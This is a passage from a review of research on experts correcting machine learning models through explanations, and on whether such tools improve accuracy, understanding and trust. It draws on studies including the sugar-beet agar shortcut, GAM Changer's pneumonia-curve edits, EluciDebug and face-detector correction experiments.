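| I would like to check ten more images | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The number of students who believed that the system had learned the correct rule rose from 6 to 11 when the explanations supported that belief, and fell to 2 when they didn't. The students were right to change their minds, since two correct answers in a row are weak evidence of which rule produced them. But the students made no corrections, so the study tested explanations, not explanatory interactive learning. Each student also saw the same images three times, and some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

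### A biologist corrects a plant disease model

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) involved a real expert in their study, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They photographed discs of healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. The camera recorded many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. A neural network learned to tell healthy from infected leaves with a balanced accuracy of 99%, which was suspiciously high because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

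Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that influenced a prediction, showed that the network was relying on the agar around the leaf when it classified infected leaves. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the answers were right, but the network could not use that difference in a farmer's field, where there is no agar.

A plant biologist examined the explanations and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers used her decision to make a mask for each image that separated leaf from background, then retrained the network with a version of the right-reasons penalty. They describe the interaction as simulated because she made one judgement for all the images instead of correcting them one at a time.

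The researchers had no images of leaves without agar, so they tested the two networks by replacing the background with a uniform value.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its own average | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The drop from 99% to 95% is not a concern because the agar still revealed the answer in the original test images. The corrected network did much better in the last row, where the original network did no better than chance. This shows that the correction took effect, but not how well the network would detect disease in a field, where light, soil and leaf position all vary.

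The correction was less successful on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. Balanced accuracy fell from 89% to 87%. Although the expert feedback correctly identified the background as a shortcut, the network still used it to some extent at every setting of the penalty. The colour images contain less information about the disease, so the network had less to use in its place.

Schramowski and colleagues also repeated the 2018 study of trust with 106 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. Those who saw wrong explanations trusted the system less even when its answers had become correct. These participants made no corrections either.

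According to the paper, the method works only if the explanations describe what the model really does and the expert's feedback is right. Later studies give reasons to worry about whether either condition holds.

### Better explanations, similar behaviour

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether correcting a model's explanations changes what it relies on. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background for each type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test it matched only by chance.

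A perfect outline of the clothing in each picture again stood in for the expert. Some methods used the outline to change the training images, as CAIPI does. The best of these added a view showing only the clothing, and raised test accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Other methods used the outline to change the explanations, as the right-reasons penalty does. They raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average but improved the explanations most, increasing the share of highlighted importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points.

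An expert who judged the correction by the new explanations would therefore have been too optimistic. One possible cause is that the penalty limits only the effect of very small changes to a pixel. That is enough in the four-pixel example, because the model is so simple that a small effect at one brightness means a small effect at every brightness. But a neural network's output can stay almost the same when a scanner's mark changes slightly and still change a lot when the mark disappears.

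Even the modest gains may be hard to reproduce. For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on data where the shortcut matched the label only by chance. A hospital that has discovered a shortcut may have no such data. The corrections helped most when the shortcut was strong and separate from the clothing. They helped less with the tint, because an outline can't separate a tint from the object it covers, and they made no notable difference when there was no shortcut.

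The gains were much larger in the 2018 experiment, where accuracy rose by up to 37 points. In that experiment, the shortcut matched the label in every training image, so a network could not learn from the labels that the shortcut was unreliable. In the 2026 experiment, at least 5% of training images contradicted the shortcut, and a network can learn something from those images without help.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods, and a combination of them, on photographs of men and women. Networks often classify such photographs by the person's surroundings. The researchers used an outline of the person as simulated feedback. Of the 22 versions they tested, only two were more accurate than the uncorrected network, which scored 74.58%. The worst scored 62.88%.

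According to the paper's summary, CAIPI might even improve accuracy. One of the paper's six CAIPI versions did, reaching 75.42%. The paper describes a test set of 257 images, but the CAIPI and baseline percentages only make sense for a set of 118, the number left after subtracting the three stated subsets from the total. With 118 images, the improvement amounts to one more image classified correctly.

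The CAIPI version whose explanations best matched the person's outline classified only 66.10% of the test photographs correctly. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because these photographs came from the same collection as the training ones and their backgrounds still contained useful clues. But the study didn't test the networks on photographs without those clues, so it can't show that the corrected networks had learned anything better. The feedback also marked only a region, not which features within it the network should use. Because the outline included clothes, the feedback could not reduce a network's reliance on a stereotype about dress.

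Experts cannot mark the image region behind some shortcuts because they cannot see the information the model uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images in which experts could see no sign of it. If a diagnostic model used that information, a radiologist could not mark where it appeared.

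*CAMEO* points out that developers who use explanations to correct a model rarely check first whether the explanations are stable, and that explanations are least reliable for images the model gets wrong.

### What real people's corrections look like

None of these 2026 experiments used corrections from a real person. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) collected corrections from 713 members of the public. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it.

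In the first of two experiments, people's final boxes covered 76% of the true face area on average, with 88% for easy images and 62% for hard ones. The researchers call this quality generally satisfactory and found that it hardly depended on whether people saw the classifier's mistakes early or late.

People failed to fix some bad boxes and also made some correct ones worse. On hard images where the box was already in exactly the right place, people moved it often enough to reduce the average overlap to 67%. A simulated expert never spoils a correct explanation, so experiments with simulated experts don't measure this kind of damage.

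A radiologist reading a sharp scan without a time limit should do better than a stranger looking at a blurred photograph for six seconds, but the outline of an early tumour is less obvious than that of a face. Pesenti and colleagues invented the classifier, so their study can't show how much such errors would harm a model. To find out, researchers would need to train one network on real experts' corrections and another on perfect ones, then test both on images without the shortcut.

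### When a sensible correction harms the whole model

A correction that is right for one example can make a model worse on others. Suppose a film review praises a moving story about "the worst day of his life", and a model classifies the review as negative because of the word "worst". Removing that word from the model would fix this prediction but would also discard a useful clue in hundreds of other reviews.

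In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether people improve a model by making such decisions one at a time. They recruited 25 people who had taken machine learning courses or built models, and gave each a model trained on 400 film reviews. The program showed 56 words in turn, each with ten short excerpts and the model's F1 scores with and without that word on a development set of 100 other reviews. The participant kept or removed the word, and the program updated the model before showing the next one.

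| Reviews used for scoring | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews, whose scores participants saw | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 test reviews, whose scores they did not see | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants watched their models improve, but the improvement did not carry over to new reviews. About 17 minutes of work produced no gain on average, though the small decline on the test set was not statistically significant and so does not show that the work did harm. With 56 decisions and only 100 reviews to check them against, some changes will look good by luck.

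The strength of a word's positive or negative meaning influenced participants' choices about three times as much as the change in F1. The average participant removed 28 words, but the F1 score supported removing only 14 of them.

Wu, Weld and Heer then simulated such decisions in 97,200 runs covering film reviews, tweets and emails, several kinds of model, and several ways of choosing changes. The changes brought no reliable benefit overall. They helped slightly with 500 labelled examples and did slight harm with 5,000. Expert knowledge about diabetes similarly helped more when there were few patients.

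This is indirect evidence about explanatory interactive learning. The participants saw no explanations of individual predictions, and their models had no planted shortcut to remove. They also started at a disadvantage, because the 56 words were the most informative about the training labels, so removing them was more likely to do harm than removing words at random. Wu, Weld and Heer mention an earlier system that gave fuller explanations, and its F1 generally rose as people gave more feedback. But they also cite a study in which real users' advice about important words helped less than ideal advice. Some algorithms that used the advice did worse than ones that ignored it.

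The contrast with the plant study suggests that a program can safely apply a correction everywhere, without asking the expert again, when the correction holds for every example. The biologist's judgement about agar was true of every image, but whether "worst" is misleading depends on the review. An expert who marks a shadow on one X-ray as irrelevant may be making either kind of correction, and the software can't determine which without asking her.

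### Safeguards

The most basic protection is a final test set that nobody sees while making corrections. Wu, Weld and Heer point out that some interactive tools lack even a separate development set, so users tune the model to the data meant for testing it. A hidden test set at least lets a developer discover that a session of corrections has failed and go back to the earlier model.

A tool can also show how a change affects the whole model as well as one example, as *Orbit* (2024) does for systems that rank search results or recommendations. This seems worthwhile but can't be enough, because participants in the film review study saw a score for the whole development set and gave it little weight. The score was also based on too few reviews to be reliable.

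Another option is to treat a correction as evidence instead of a requirement. The right-reasons penalty already does this, since a model can keep using a marked feature if doing so improves its answers enough. Teso and Kersting suggest giving CAIPI's altered copies less weight when the person may be mistaken. Wu, Weld and Heer also recommend asking people for broader contributions, such as finding faults in the training data or sorting a model's errors by cause. They did not test whether any of these remedies would have helped their participants.

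Developers should also test the model's behaviour directly, because improved explanations can be misleading. Dembinsky and colleagues showed each network only the clothing, then only the shortcut, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. If a network scored 80% on clothing alone and 30% on the shortcut alone, the difference would be 50 points, and a successful correction should increase it. A hospital could similarly erase the scanner's mark from scans the model has never seen, or add it to scans of healthy patients, and check whether the diagnoses change.

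## Do tools for expert participation make models easier to understand?

A heat map had shown the plant biologist that the network relied on the agar, so she could reject it as a reason. Researchers have built many tools that give experts some view of a model and some way to change it, and often say these tools make models more transparent. "Transparent" can mean three different things, and a tool may provide some of them without the others.

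A model is readable if someone could follow how it gets from the inputs to a prediction, as with a short list of rules. A person understands a model if they can work out what it will predict for a new case, and why. A record of how developers built the model lists where the data came from, what people changed and why.

After clinicians had chosen 11 laboratory tests for the asthma model, its logistic regression still had 614 nonzero weights, each readable but together too many to keep in mind. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) points out that even readable kinds of model become hard to interpret when they are large. It also cites an experiment in which simpler, more transparent models did not necessarily help people predict what the model would do, and transparency may even have made it harder for them to correct its mistakes. Conversely, a doctor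 may learn from experience which patients a neural network gets wrong without being able to read any of the network. A hospital can also document a project thoroughly without anyone understanding the model.

### Editing a risk curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* introduced GAM Changer in 2022, a tool for editing generalised additive models, the type whose separate curves revealed the odd patterns in the pneumonia data. A doctor picks a feature, and the program draws a curve showing how each value raises or lowers the predicted risk. She can then select part of the curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or force it to rise throughout.

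The pneumonia model's age curve had two strange parts. The predicted chance of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and patients over 100 had about the same risk as patients 30 years younger. A machine learning researcher edited both parts while discussing them with a doctor on a video call. They replaced the jump with a straight line from age 81 to age 87. The scores below, in log odds, are invented to illustrate such an edit.

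| Age | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 82 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 83 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 84 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 85 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 86 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 87 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If two patients are 86 and 87 and each one's other features add up to −2, the original model gives the 86-year-old a total of −1.80, or a 14.2% chance of death, and the 87-year-old a total of −1.56, or 17.4%. The edit raises the 86-year-old's total to −1.60, or 16.8%. It raises the predicted risk for everyone aged 82 to 86 and changes nobody else's. The team wanted this because a hospital using the original curve might have denied care to people just below the jump.

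For patients over 100, they raised the scores to match those of slightly younger patients. GAM Changer immediately showed the effects on the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. Of the 28 in the edited range, the model now wrongly classified two more as positive, which lowered its overall accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that the edit disproportionately affected women. However, the 5,000 were a sample of the training patients, so these figures are a poor guide to how the edited model would perform on new patients.

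The team did not know whether people over 100 were at higher risk. Those who live that long may be unusually good at recovering from pneumonia. The doctors would rather treat some patients unnecessarily than deprive others of care, and the researchers say they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms more harmful. The finished curve therefore combines patterns in the data with doctors' values, and a reader can't tell them apart by looking at it. Editing leaves the model as readable as before but makes a record of the edits more important.

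GAM Changer records each edit with the time and a message in which the user can give her reasons. It lets her return to any earlier version and requires her to confirm every edit before she saves the model. One data scientist who tried it said that the history would help in writing documentation for auditors. The history will help auditors less if the user only describes the edit, as in "smoothed age", without giving her reasons.

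The choice of editing tool can also depend on medical knowledge. A doctor on the team edited a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. When breathing was faster than normal, the risk curve wobbled where the doctor expected it only to rise. A straight line would have removed the wobbles, but also a plateau that the doctor recognised. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe moderately fast and rarely need treatment for sepsis. The doctor chose the tool that forces a curve to rise while changing it as little as possible. It uses a method called isotonic regression, which finds new scores g that minimise

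Σ n_b (g_b − f_b)², with g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ and so on

Here b is a narrow range of breathing rates, f_b is its old score and n_b is the number of patients in it. If a range with 30 patients has a score of 0.40 and the next, with 10 patients, has a score of 0.30, both become 0.375. The new score is closer to that of the larger group, and a real plateau remains.

Seven data scientists tested GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment, in sessions of about an hour. On average, they rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. But all seven already built additive models at work, and the researchers did not test whether the participants understood the loan model better afterwards.

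The participants also drew different conclusions from the same curve. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people who have hardly borrowed before may be less likely to repay on time. Two of the five raised the low scores anyway, one because they did not want applicants penalized for having no debt. Another would have asked finance experts first. Both participants who raised the scores worked in lending, where companies must explain their decisions to applicants, and both routinely removed patterns that looked odd. Such edits make a model easier to explain by changing what it does, whether or not the original pattern was right.

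### Correcting a model through its explanations

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested how well users understood a model. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It shows which words in a message counted towards each topic, and a bar chart of every word the model uses. A user who disagrees can add a word, remove one, or drag its bar up or down.

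The model, known as naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It estimates how common a word is in a topic as

Pr(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in that topic's training messages, and the sums cover all the words in the model. The extra count p is normally 1, so that a word missing from those messages doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose the model has ten words, which appear a total of 41 times in each topic's messages. "Goalie" appears twice in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages. Its probability is 3/51 for hockey and 1/51 for baseball, so each "goalie" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 3.

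When a user drags the hockey bar for "goalie" upwards, the program increases p. If p becomes 10, the probability for hockey is 12/60, and each "goalie" multiplies the odds by about 10. This adjustment gives the model information that it might otherwise have needed many more labelled messages to learn.

The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them half an hour to make the program as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Everyone then took a test about a similar program that had learned from three short messages on swimming and tennis. They predicted how it would classify 12 more messages and gave reasons, which were graded by a researcher who did not know each participant's group.

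The group with explanations scored 52% higher, although both groups had helped train a model and the group that could only label messages had labelled more of them, an average of 182 each compared with 47. Labelling evidently taught them rather little about how the program worked, so participation alone is not enough to produce understanding.

The size of the difference is less certain. During the test, only the group with explanations had a chart of the important words like the one in the program. Much of that group's advantage came from noticing words with no obvious connection to the topic, which such a chart would reveal. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of making corrections, because the same people did both.

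Participants who understood their model did not necessarily have the better one. EluciDebug starts with only ten words to avoid overwhelming people. The researchers later rebuilt each participant's model using every word in the messages that person had labelled.

| Words in the model | F1 with explanations | F1 with labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Short list, as used in the experiment | 0.85 | 0.77 |
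| All words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The rebuilt models used only the labels, so people who had spent their time adjusting words lost the benefit of that work. Still, the most accurate models came from people who had seen no explanations, and those models used too many words for anyone to check on a bar chart.

These results are from 2015. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady et al., 2021) mentions a similar result from a 2019 experiment, in which interactive explanations improved both measured and self-reported understanding of an algorithm. EluciDebug worked because its model was simple enough to explain almost completely. A neural network has far too many weights to display this way, so tools for larger models have to show people something simpler than the model.

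### Pictures of models too large to read

Visual analytics systems combine interactive charts of a model and its data. Subramonyam and Hullman describe many examples in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*. In DataDebugger, each training example is a dot on a scatterplot. An analyst can see that dots labelled "knitwear" and "sweater" are mixed together, and correct the labels that are wrong. INFUSE lets domain experts help choose features. With SUMMIT, an analyst can check that an image classifier distinguishes black bears from brown bears by their colour.

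Such a chart simplifies what the model computes. A network may represent each image by hundreds of numbers, which a scatterplot has to reduce to two. t-SNE, a popular way of doing this, is designed to keep similar images close together, but without careful tuning it can produce clusters that don't exist in the original numbers. Subramonyam and Hullman found t-SNE or similar techniques in 16 of the 52 papers they examined. If an expert sees two groups of patients on such a plot, the grouping may come from the disease, the model or the plotting software.

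Other tools automate most of the work of building a model by trying many model types and settings and keeping those that perform best. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that a technically skilled user should ideally be able to adjust the problem, explore the data and limit which models the software considers. But they reported that many of the tools available in 2022 hid both how they built models and how those models made predictions. They argue that this can make the models less accurate as well as harder to understand, because experts can't tell where their knowledge would help.

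Automation can also produce a readable model without a useful record of how it was built. Suppose the software tries a thousand models and returns a decision tree with six branches. A doctor could follow every branch and notice that the tree doesn't use blood pressure. But without a log of the search, she wouldn't know whether the software dropped it because it didn't improve the predictions or because half the values were blank.

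### What evaluations of these tools measured

Subramonyam and Hullman sampled papers published up to 2022 that presented visual tools for bringing human knowledge into machine learning. To find out what users needed, researchers consulted machine learning specialists in 26 of the 52 papers and domain experts in only five. Only five papers included both groups. Studies at this stage had 2 to 20 participants, and in three papers the authors themselves served as the experts. Several research teams later asked the people who had helped design a tool to evaluate it.

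Most of the demonstrations used familiar data, such as ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which are standard collections of labelled images. Researchers have studied these so thoroughly that a tool can look successful by displaying patterns they already know. It is much harder to show a cardiologist something useful in records that nobody has analysed before.

Every paper in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample included a case study in which someone, sometimes an imaginary user, gained an insight from the tool. Only 19 described or measured what happened to the model when someone acted on an insight. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof, since it shows that a tool can help once but not that it helps on average. They say their sample was not comprehensive. The sample also left out papers focused on how people understand or trust a model in later use, so it is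 better evidence about whether these tools improve models than about whether they improve understanding.

Sperrle and colleagues looked more directly at understanding. They examined 71 evaluations, published from 2012 to 2020, of systems in which people interact with a model. The median evaluation had six participants. In 65% of the evaluations, researchers collected only qualitative evidence, such as interviews and remarks participants made while using the system.

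Six people can be enough to find out that a button is confusing, but not to measure an improvement in understanding. If researchers give a useless tool to three of the six at random, those three will still get the three highest scores on a test of understanding one time in 20. So even the best possible result would only just reach the usual standard for statistical significance.

Few of the researchers tried to measure understanding. Thirteen papers gave the transparency of the model as a motive without measuring it, and only two studies, both from the same paper, measured it. More papers, 14%, measured interpretability, which Sperrle and colleagues define as whether users can understand why a system behaves as it does. Nobody measured how faithfully the explanations described the model. These papers were the better-tested part of the field. Sperrle and colleagues kept only 67 of the 121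 papers they collected, most often excluding a paper because its researchers had not obtained feedback from experts.

### Satisfied but no wiser

If most evaluations rely on what people say about a tool, it matters whether people can tell when they have understood something. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with 189 members of the American public. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming a state pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases, then did ten more without help.

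After each practice case, all participants saw the right answer. A third saw nothing else. Another third also received a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The rest also received an explanation, but it only restated the answer, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run.

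In the test, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received empty ones and 2.87 for those who had received none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. But these two groups' satisfaction with the program differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown that the useful explanations worked better.

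Shymanski and colleagues also expected empty explanations to leave people more satisfied than no explanations, but they found no significant difference. Satisfaction with the practice session did give some indication of performance, since more satisfied people tended to make smaller errors in the test (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39). Satisfaction with the program itself was unrelated to error.

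The participants were laypeople learning an unfamiliar task, and none of them helped to build anything. The paper cites evidence that ratings from experts in a field are more informative, which is plausible. A doctor should notice when an explanation of a diagnosis is uninformative. But she may be worse at noticing when a sensible explanation doesn't match what the model does. Sperrle and colleagues quote a research team that found participants in its study of an explanation tool were eager to make sense of explanations without first asking whether they were correct.

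### What clinicians and developers could each see

Experts can also learn about a model by working alongside its developers. In *(De)troubling transparency*, Winter and Carusi (2022) studied a British hospital team developing a program to find patients with a rare form of pulmonary hypertension, a serious lung disease that often takes more than a year to diagnose. In 2019 they interviewed a clinician, a biomedical scientist and a data scientist, and observed weekly meetings where specialists decide on diagnoses and treatment.

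The clinician and the biomedical scientist knew what the labels for the hospital's own patients meant, because those labels came from diagnoses agreed at such meetings. They also knew that other hospitals used the diagnostic codes somewhat differently, and the clinician spent a lot of time checking the codes.

The clinician could see much less of the algorithm. Developers from a bioinformatics company interviewed the clinician about which variables mattered and which other diseases looked similar, but did not explain why they asked. The clinician assumed the developers wanted to avoid biasing the system.

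At one point the model performed so well that the data scientist became suspicious, took its outputs to the hospital and asked the other two for help. The data scientist withheld the accuracy figure, fearing that they would be devastated when a more realistic model scored lower. The clinician described one way a model could look too good. Patients often receive the code for the disease shortly before doctors refer them to the specialist centre, so a model that uses this code is only repeating another doctor's conclusion. The team also had to decide how long before the diagnosis each patient's record should end, because a warning the day before would be worthless.

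The data scientist knew the score but needed help to explain it, which the clinician could give without knowing the score. Winter and Carusi argue that this kind of collaboration makes a model transparent enough for clinicians to accept it. They acknowledge that the clinicians gained an understanding of the data, which did not require a direct understanding of how the algorithm worked. This understanding is useful, since the most dangerous feature of the pneumonia model also came from the data. But the study rests on three interviews with people who were invested in the project, and nobody tested whether the clinician could predict what the program would do with a new patient.

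Hong and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale when they interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. The practitioners described interpretability less as a property of a model than as something people in different roles work out together, from planning the model to deploying it.

Understanding gained in conversation is hard to pass on. A doctor at another hospital who received the finished screening program would not have taken part in these discussions. Unless someone had written it down, she could not learn which codes the team had removed or how long before diagnosis the training records ended.

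## Does giving feedback make people trust a model more?

Winter and Carusi argue that working with developers can make a model transparent enough for clinicians to accept it, but three interviews can't establish that. Experiments by several teams conflict on whether contributing to a model or controlling its outputs changes how much people trust it.

Giving feedback might increase trust because people accept a decision more readily when they have had a say in it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) summarises two psychology studies from the 1990s. In one, members of decision-making teams placed more trust in a leader who considered their input, and were more confident afterwards that the decision was right. In the other, people thought a procedure fairer and trusted it more if they could give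 their views. But both studies also found that trust fell when the decision-maker ignored people's views. A hospital that asks its doctors to comment on a model and then changes nothing might therefore leave them trusting the model less than if it had never asked.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among its causes. If this is right, giving people a little control should make them more willing to use an imperfect model.

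In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this with a forecasting task. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and estimated the student's percentile on a maths test. (A student at the 70th percentile scored higher than 70% of students.) They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Their bonus depended on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose.

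The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it. They ran the first study with 288 people in a university laboratory and the second with 816 people online.

| Study | What people could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Laboratory | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
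| Online | nothing | 47% |
| Online | every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

About as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though 2 percentiles is a tiny change to a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.33.

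In a third study, 818 people used the model to make ten forecasts by an assigned method, saw how far off the forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to adjust them. The people who could adjust the forecasts also rated the model more highly relative to themselves. However, the other group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't yet seen how poorly they did at the task.

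None of these participants helped to build the model. They changed its outputs, but their changes didn't affect its forecasts for later students. The studies therefore show that people are more willing to use a model when they can change its outputs, which is related to the claim about participation but different from it.

Choosing a model is also not quite the same as trusting it. In their first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in people's stated confidence in the model. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts made the model a better option, and a person might value that right because she distrusts the model. In a supplementary study, the right to adjust forecasts raised the share of people who used the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and it also raised the share who used another person's forecasts, from 21% to 41%.

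Forecasters come closer to building a model when they choose which one to use or change its settings. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that this control can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterwards. Fewer adjustments would be a better sign of trust than the choices in the Dietvorst studies, because people would be accepting forecasts they could have changed.

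Dietvorst and colleagues told participants nothing about how the model reached its forecasts. Control might matter only because people don't know how the model works, in which case an explanation might have worked as well as letting participants adjust the forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that a tangible sense of control may do more to overcome aversion than showing people how a model works.

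### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked people to correct a system's mistakes, which is much closer to what experts do when they help train a model. In their 2020 experiment, 153 online workers reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. In 18 of the photographs, it had missed a face or put a box around something else.

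Half of the experimental groups corrected the boxes by deleting wrong ones and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly learned. The other groups only said whether the boxes in each photograph were right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, and nobody's feedback changed anything. In each group, the system's accuracy over the three rounds rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

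At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The average of the three ratings was the measure of trust. Participants also estimated the system's accuracy after each round, and researchers sometimes use these estimates as an indirect measure of trust.

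Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect on trust was fairly small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ratings. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't.

Participants noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, but this had no significant effect on their trust. People who saw it improve were more likely than those who saw no change to agree that it used their corrections properly. Even these people, who had reason to think their corrections were helping, did not trust the system more, although the studies of having a say would predict that they would.

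The researchers' explanation is that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. A participant can confirm a good box quickly, but she has to stop and redraw a bad one, so she may remember the bad ones better. She may also resent the work. The researchers required a response to every photograph, and people who can choose when to make corrections might feel differently.

The people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning, so the design could not separate the effects of the two. Someone who thinks a system is learning might judge its remaining mistakes more harshly.

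### The 2026 extension

The same researchers tried to separate the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They kept the 2020 data from people who had seen a constant 80% accuracy and recruited two new groups, for a total of 107 participants. One new group corrected boxes without expecting the system to learn. The other only marked the system's output for each photograph as right or wrong, but believed the system was learning from their answers.

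They also ran two experiments with text, the first with 144 online workers and the second with 94 computer science students. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that had counted most towards its answer. One group only reviewed the program's output, supposedly for quality control. Another corrected its answers and rated how relevant the words were. A third did the same and also replaced the program's words with their own. Again, the program was right 80% of the time and never learned from the feedback.

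| Experiment | Participants | Effect of more detailed correction on trust | Effect on estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | lower (p < 0.01) | lower (p < 0.01) |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | not significant | not significant (p = 0.05) |
| Textbooks, online workers | 144 | not significant (p = 0.43) | not significant (p = 0.39) |
| Textbooks, students | 94 | not significant (p = 0.23) | not significant (p = 0.42) |

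According to the 2026 paper's abstract, correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The introduction also presents both effects as findings of the enlarged face experiment, but the results section shows that neither difference was significant. The system's accuracy never changed, so the experiment also could not have shown what happens when a system improves. The abstract describes the 2020 findings much better than the new ones.

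The only significant effect of correcting boxes in the enlarged experiment was that people who did so thought the system had got worse over the three rounds, compared with people who only judged the photographs. The 2020 experiment included the same question and found no such effect, but it did find differences in trust and estimated accuracy. The results therefore differed on all three measures, even though about half the enlarged experiment's data came from the original.

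This apparent contradiction may only reflect how close some of these results were to the cut-off for significance. The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and here it had to exceed about 3.93 to count as significant. It was 3.95 for perceived change and 3.71 for estimated accuracy. Although only the first passed the cut-off, both are weak evidence that correcting boxes gives people a slightly worse impression of a system. The 2020 experiment is now the only evidence of an effect on trust itself.

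Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any measure, possibly because the belief was not very strong. When asked whether the system correctly used their feedback, people who were meant to believe it was learning answered 4.71 out of 7 on average, not far above the neutral answer of 4.

The researchers excluded 10 of the 104 students for poor performance, but the figures they report for the trust test fit a sample of 104, so they seem to have left those 10 in. This probably matters little because the result is so far from significant.

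### Matters of fact and matters of opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the different results for faces and textbooks to how subjective the corrections were. A face is either inside a box or not, so correcting a box means fixing the system's mistake. Choosing the five words that best reveal a passage's topic is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. On this view, corrections reduce trust only when they concern matters of fact.

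The two tasks also differed in other ways. Only the text program explained its answers, and it did so for every participant. People reviewed 30 photographs per round but only 15 passages, so they saw half as many mistakes in the text task. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control how subjective the task was and that the explanations may have contributed.

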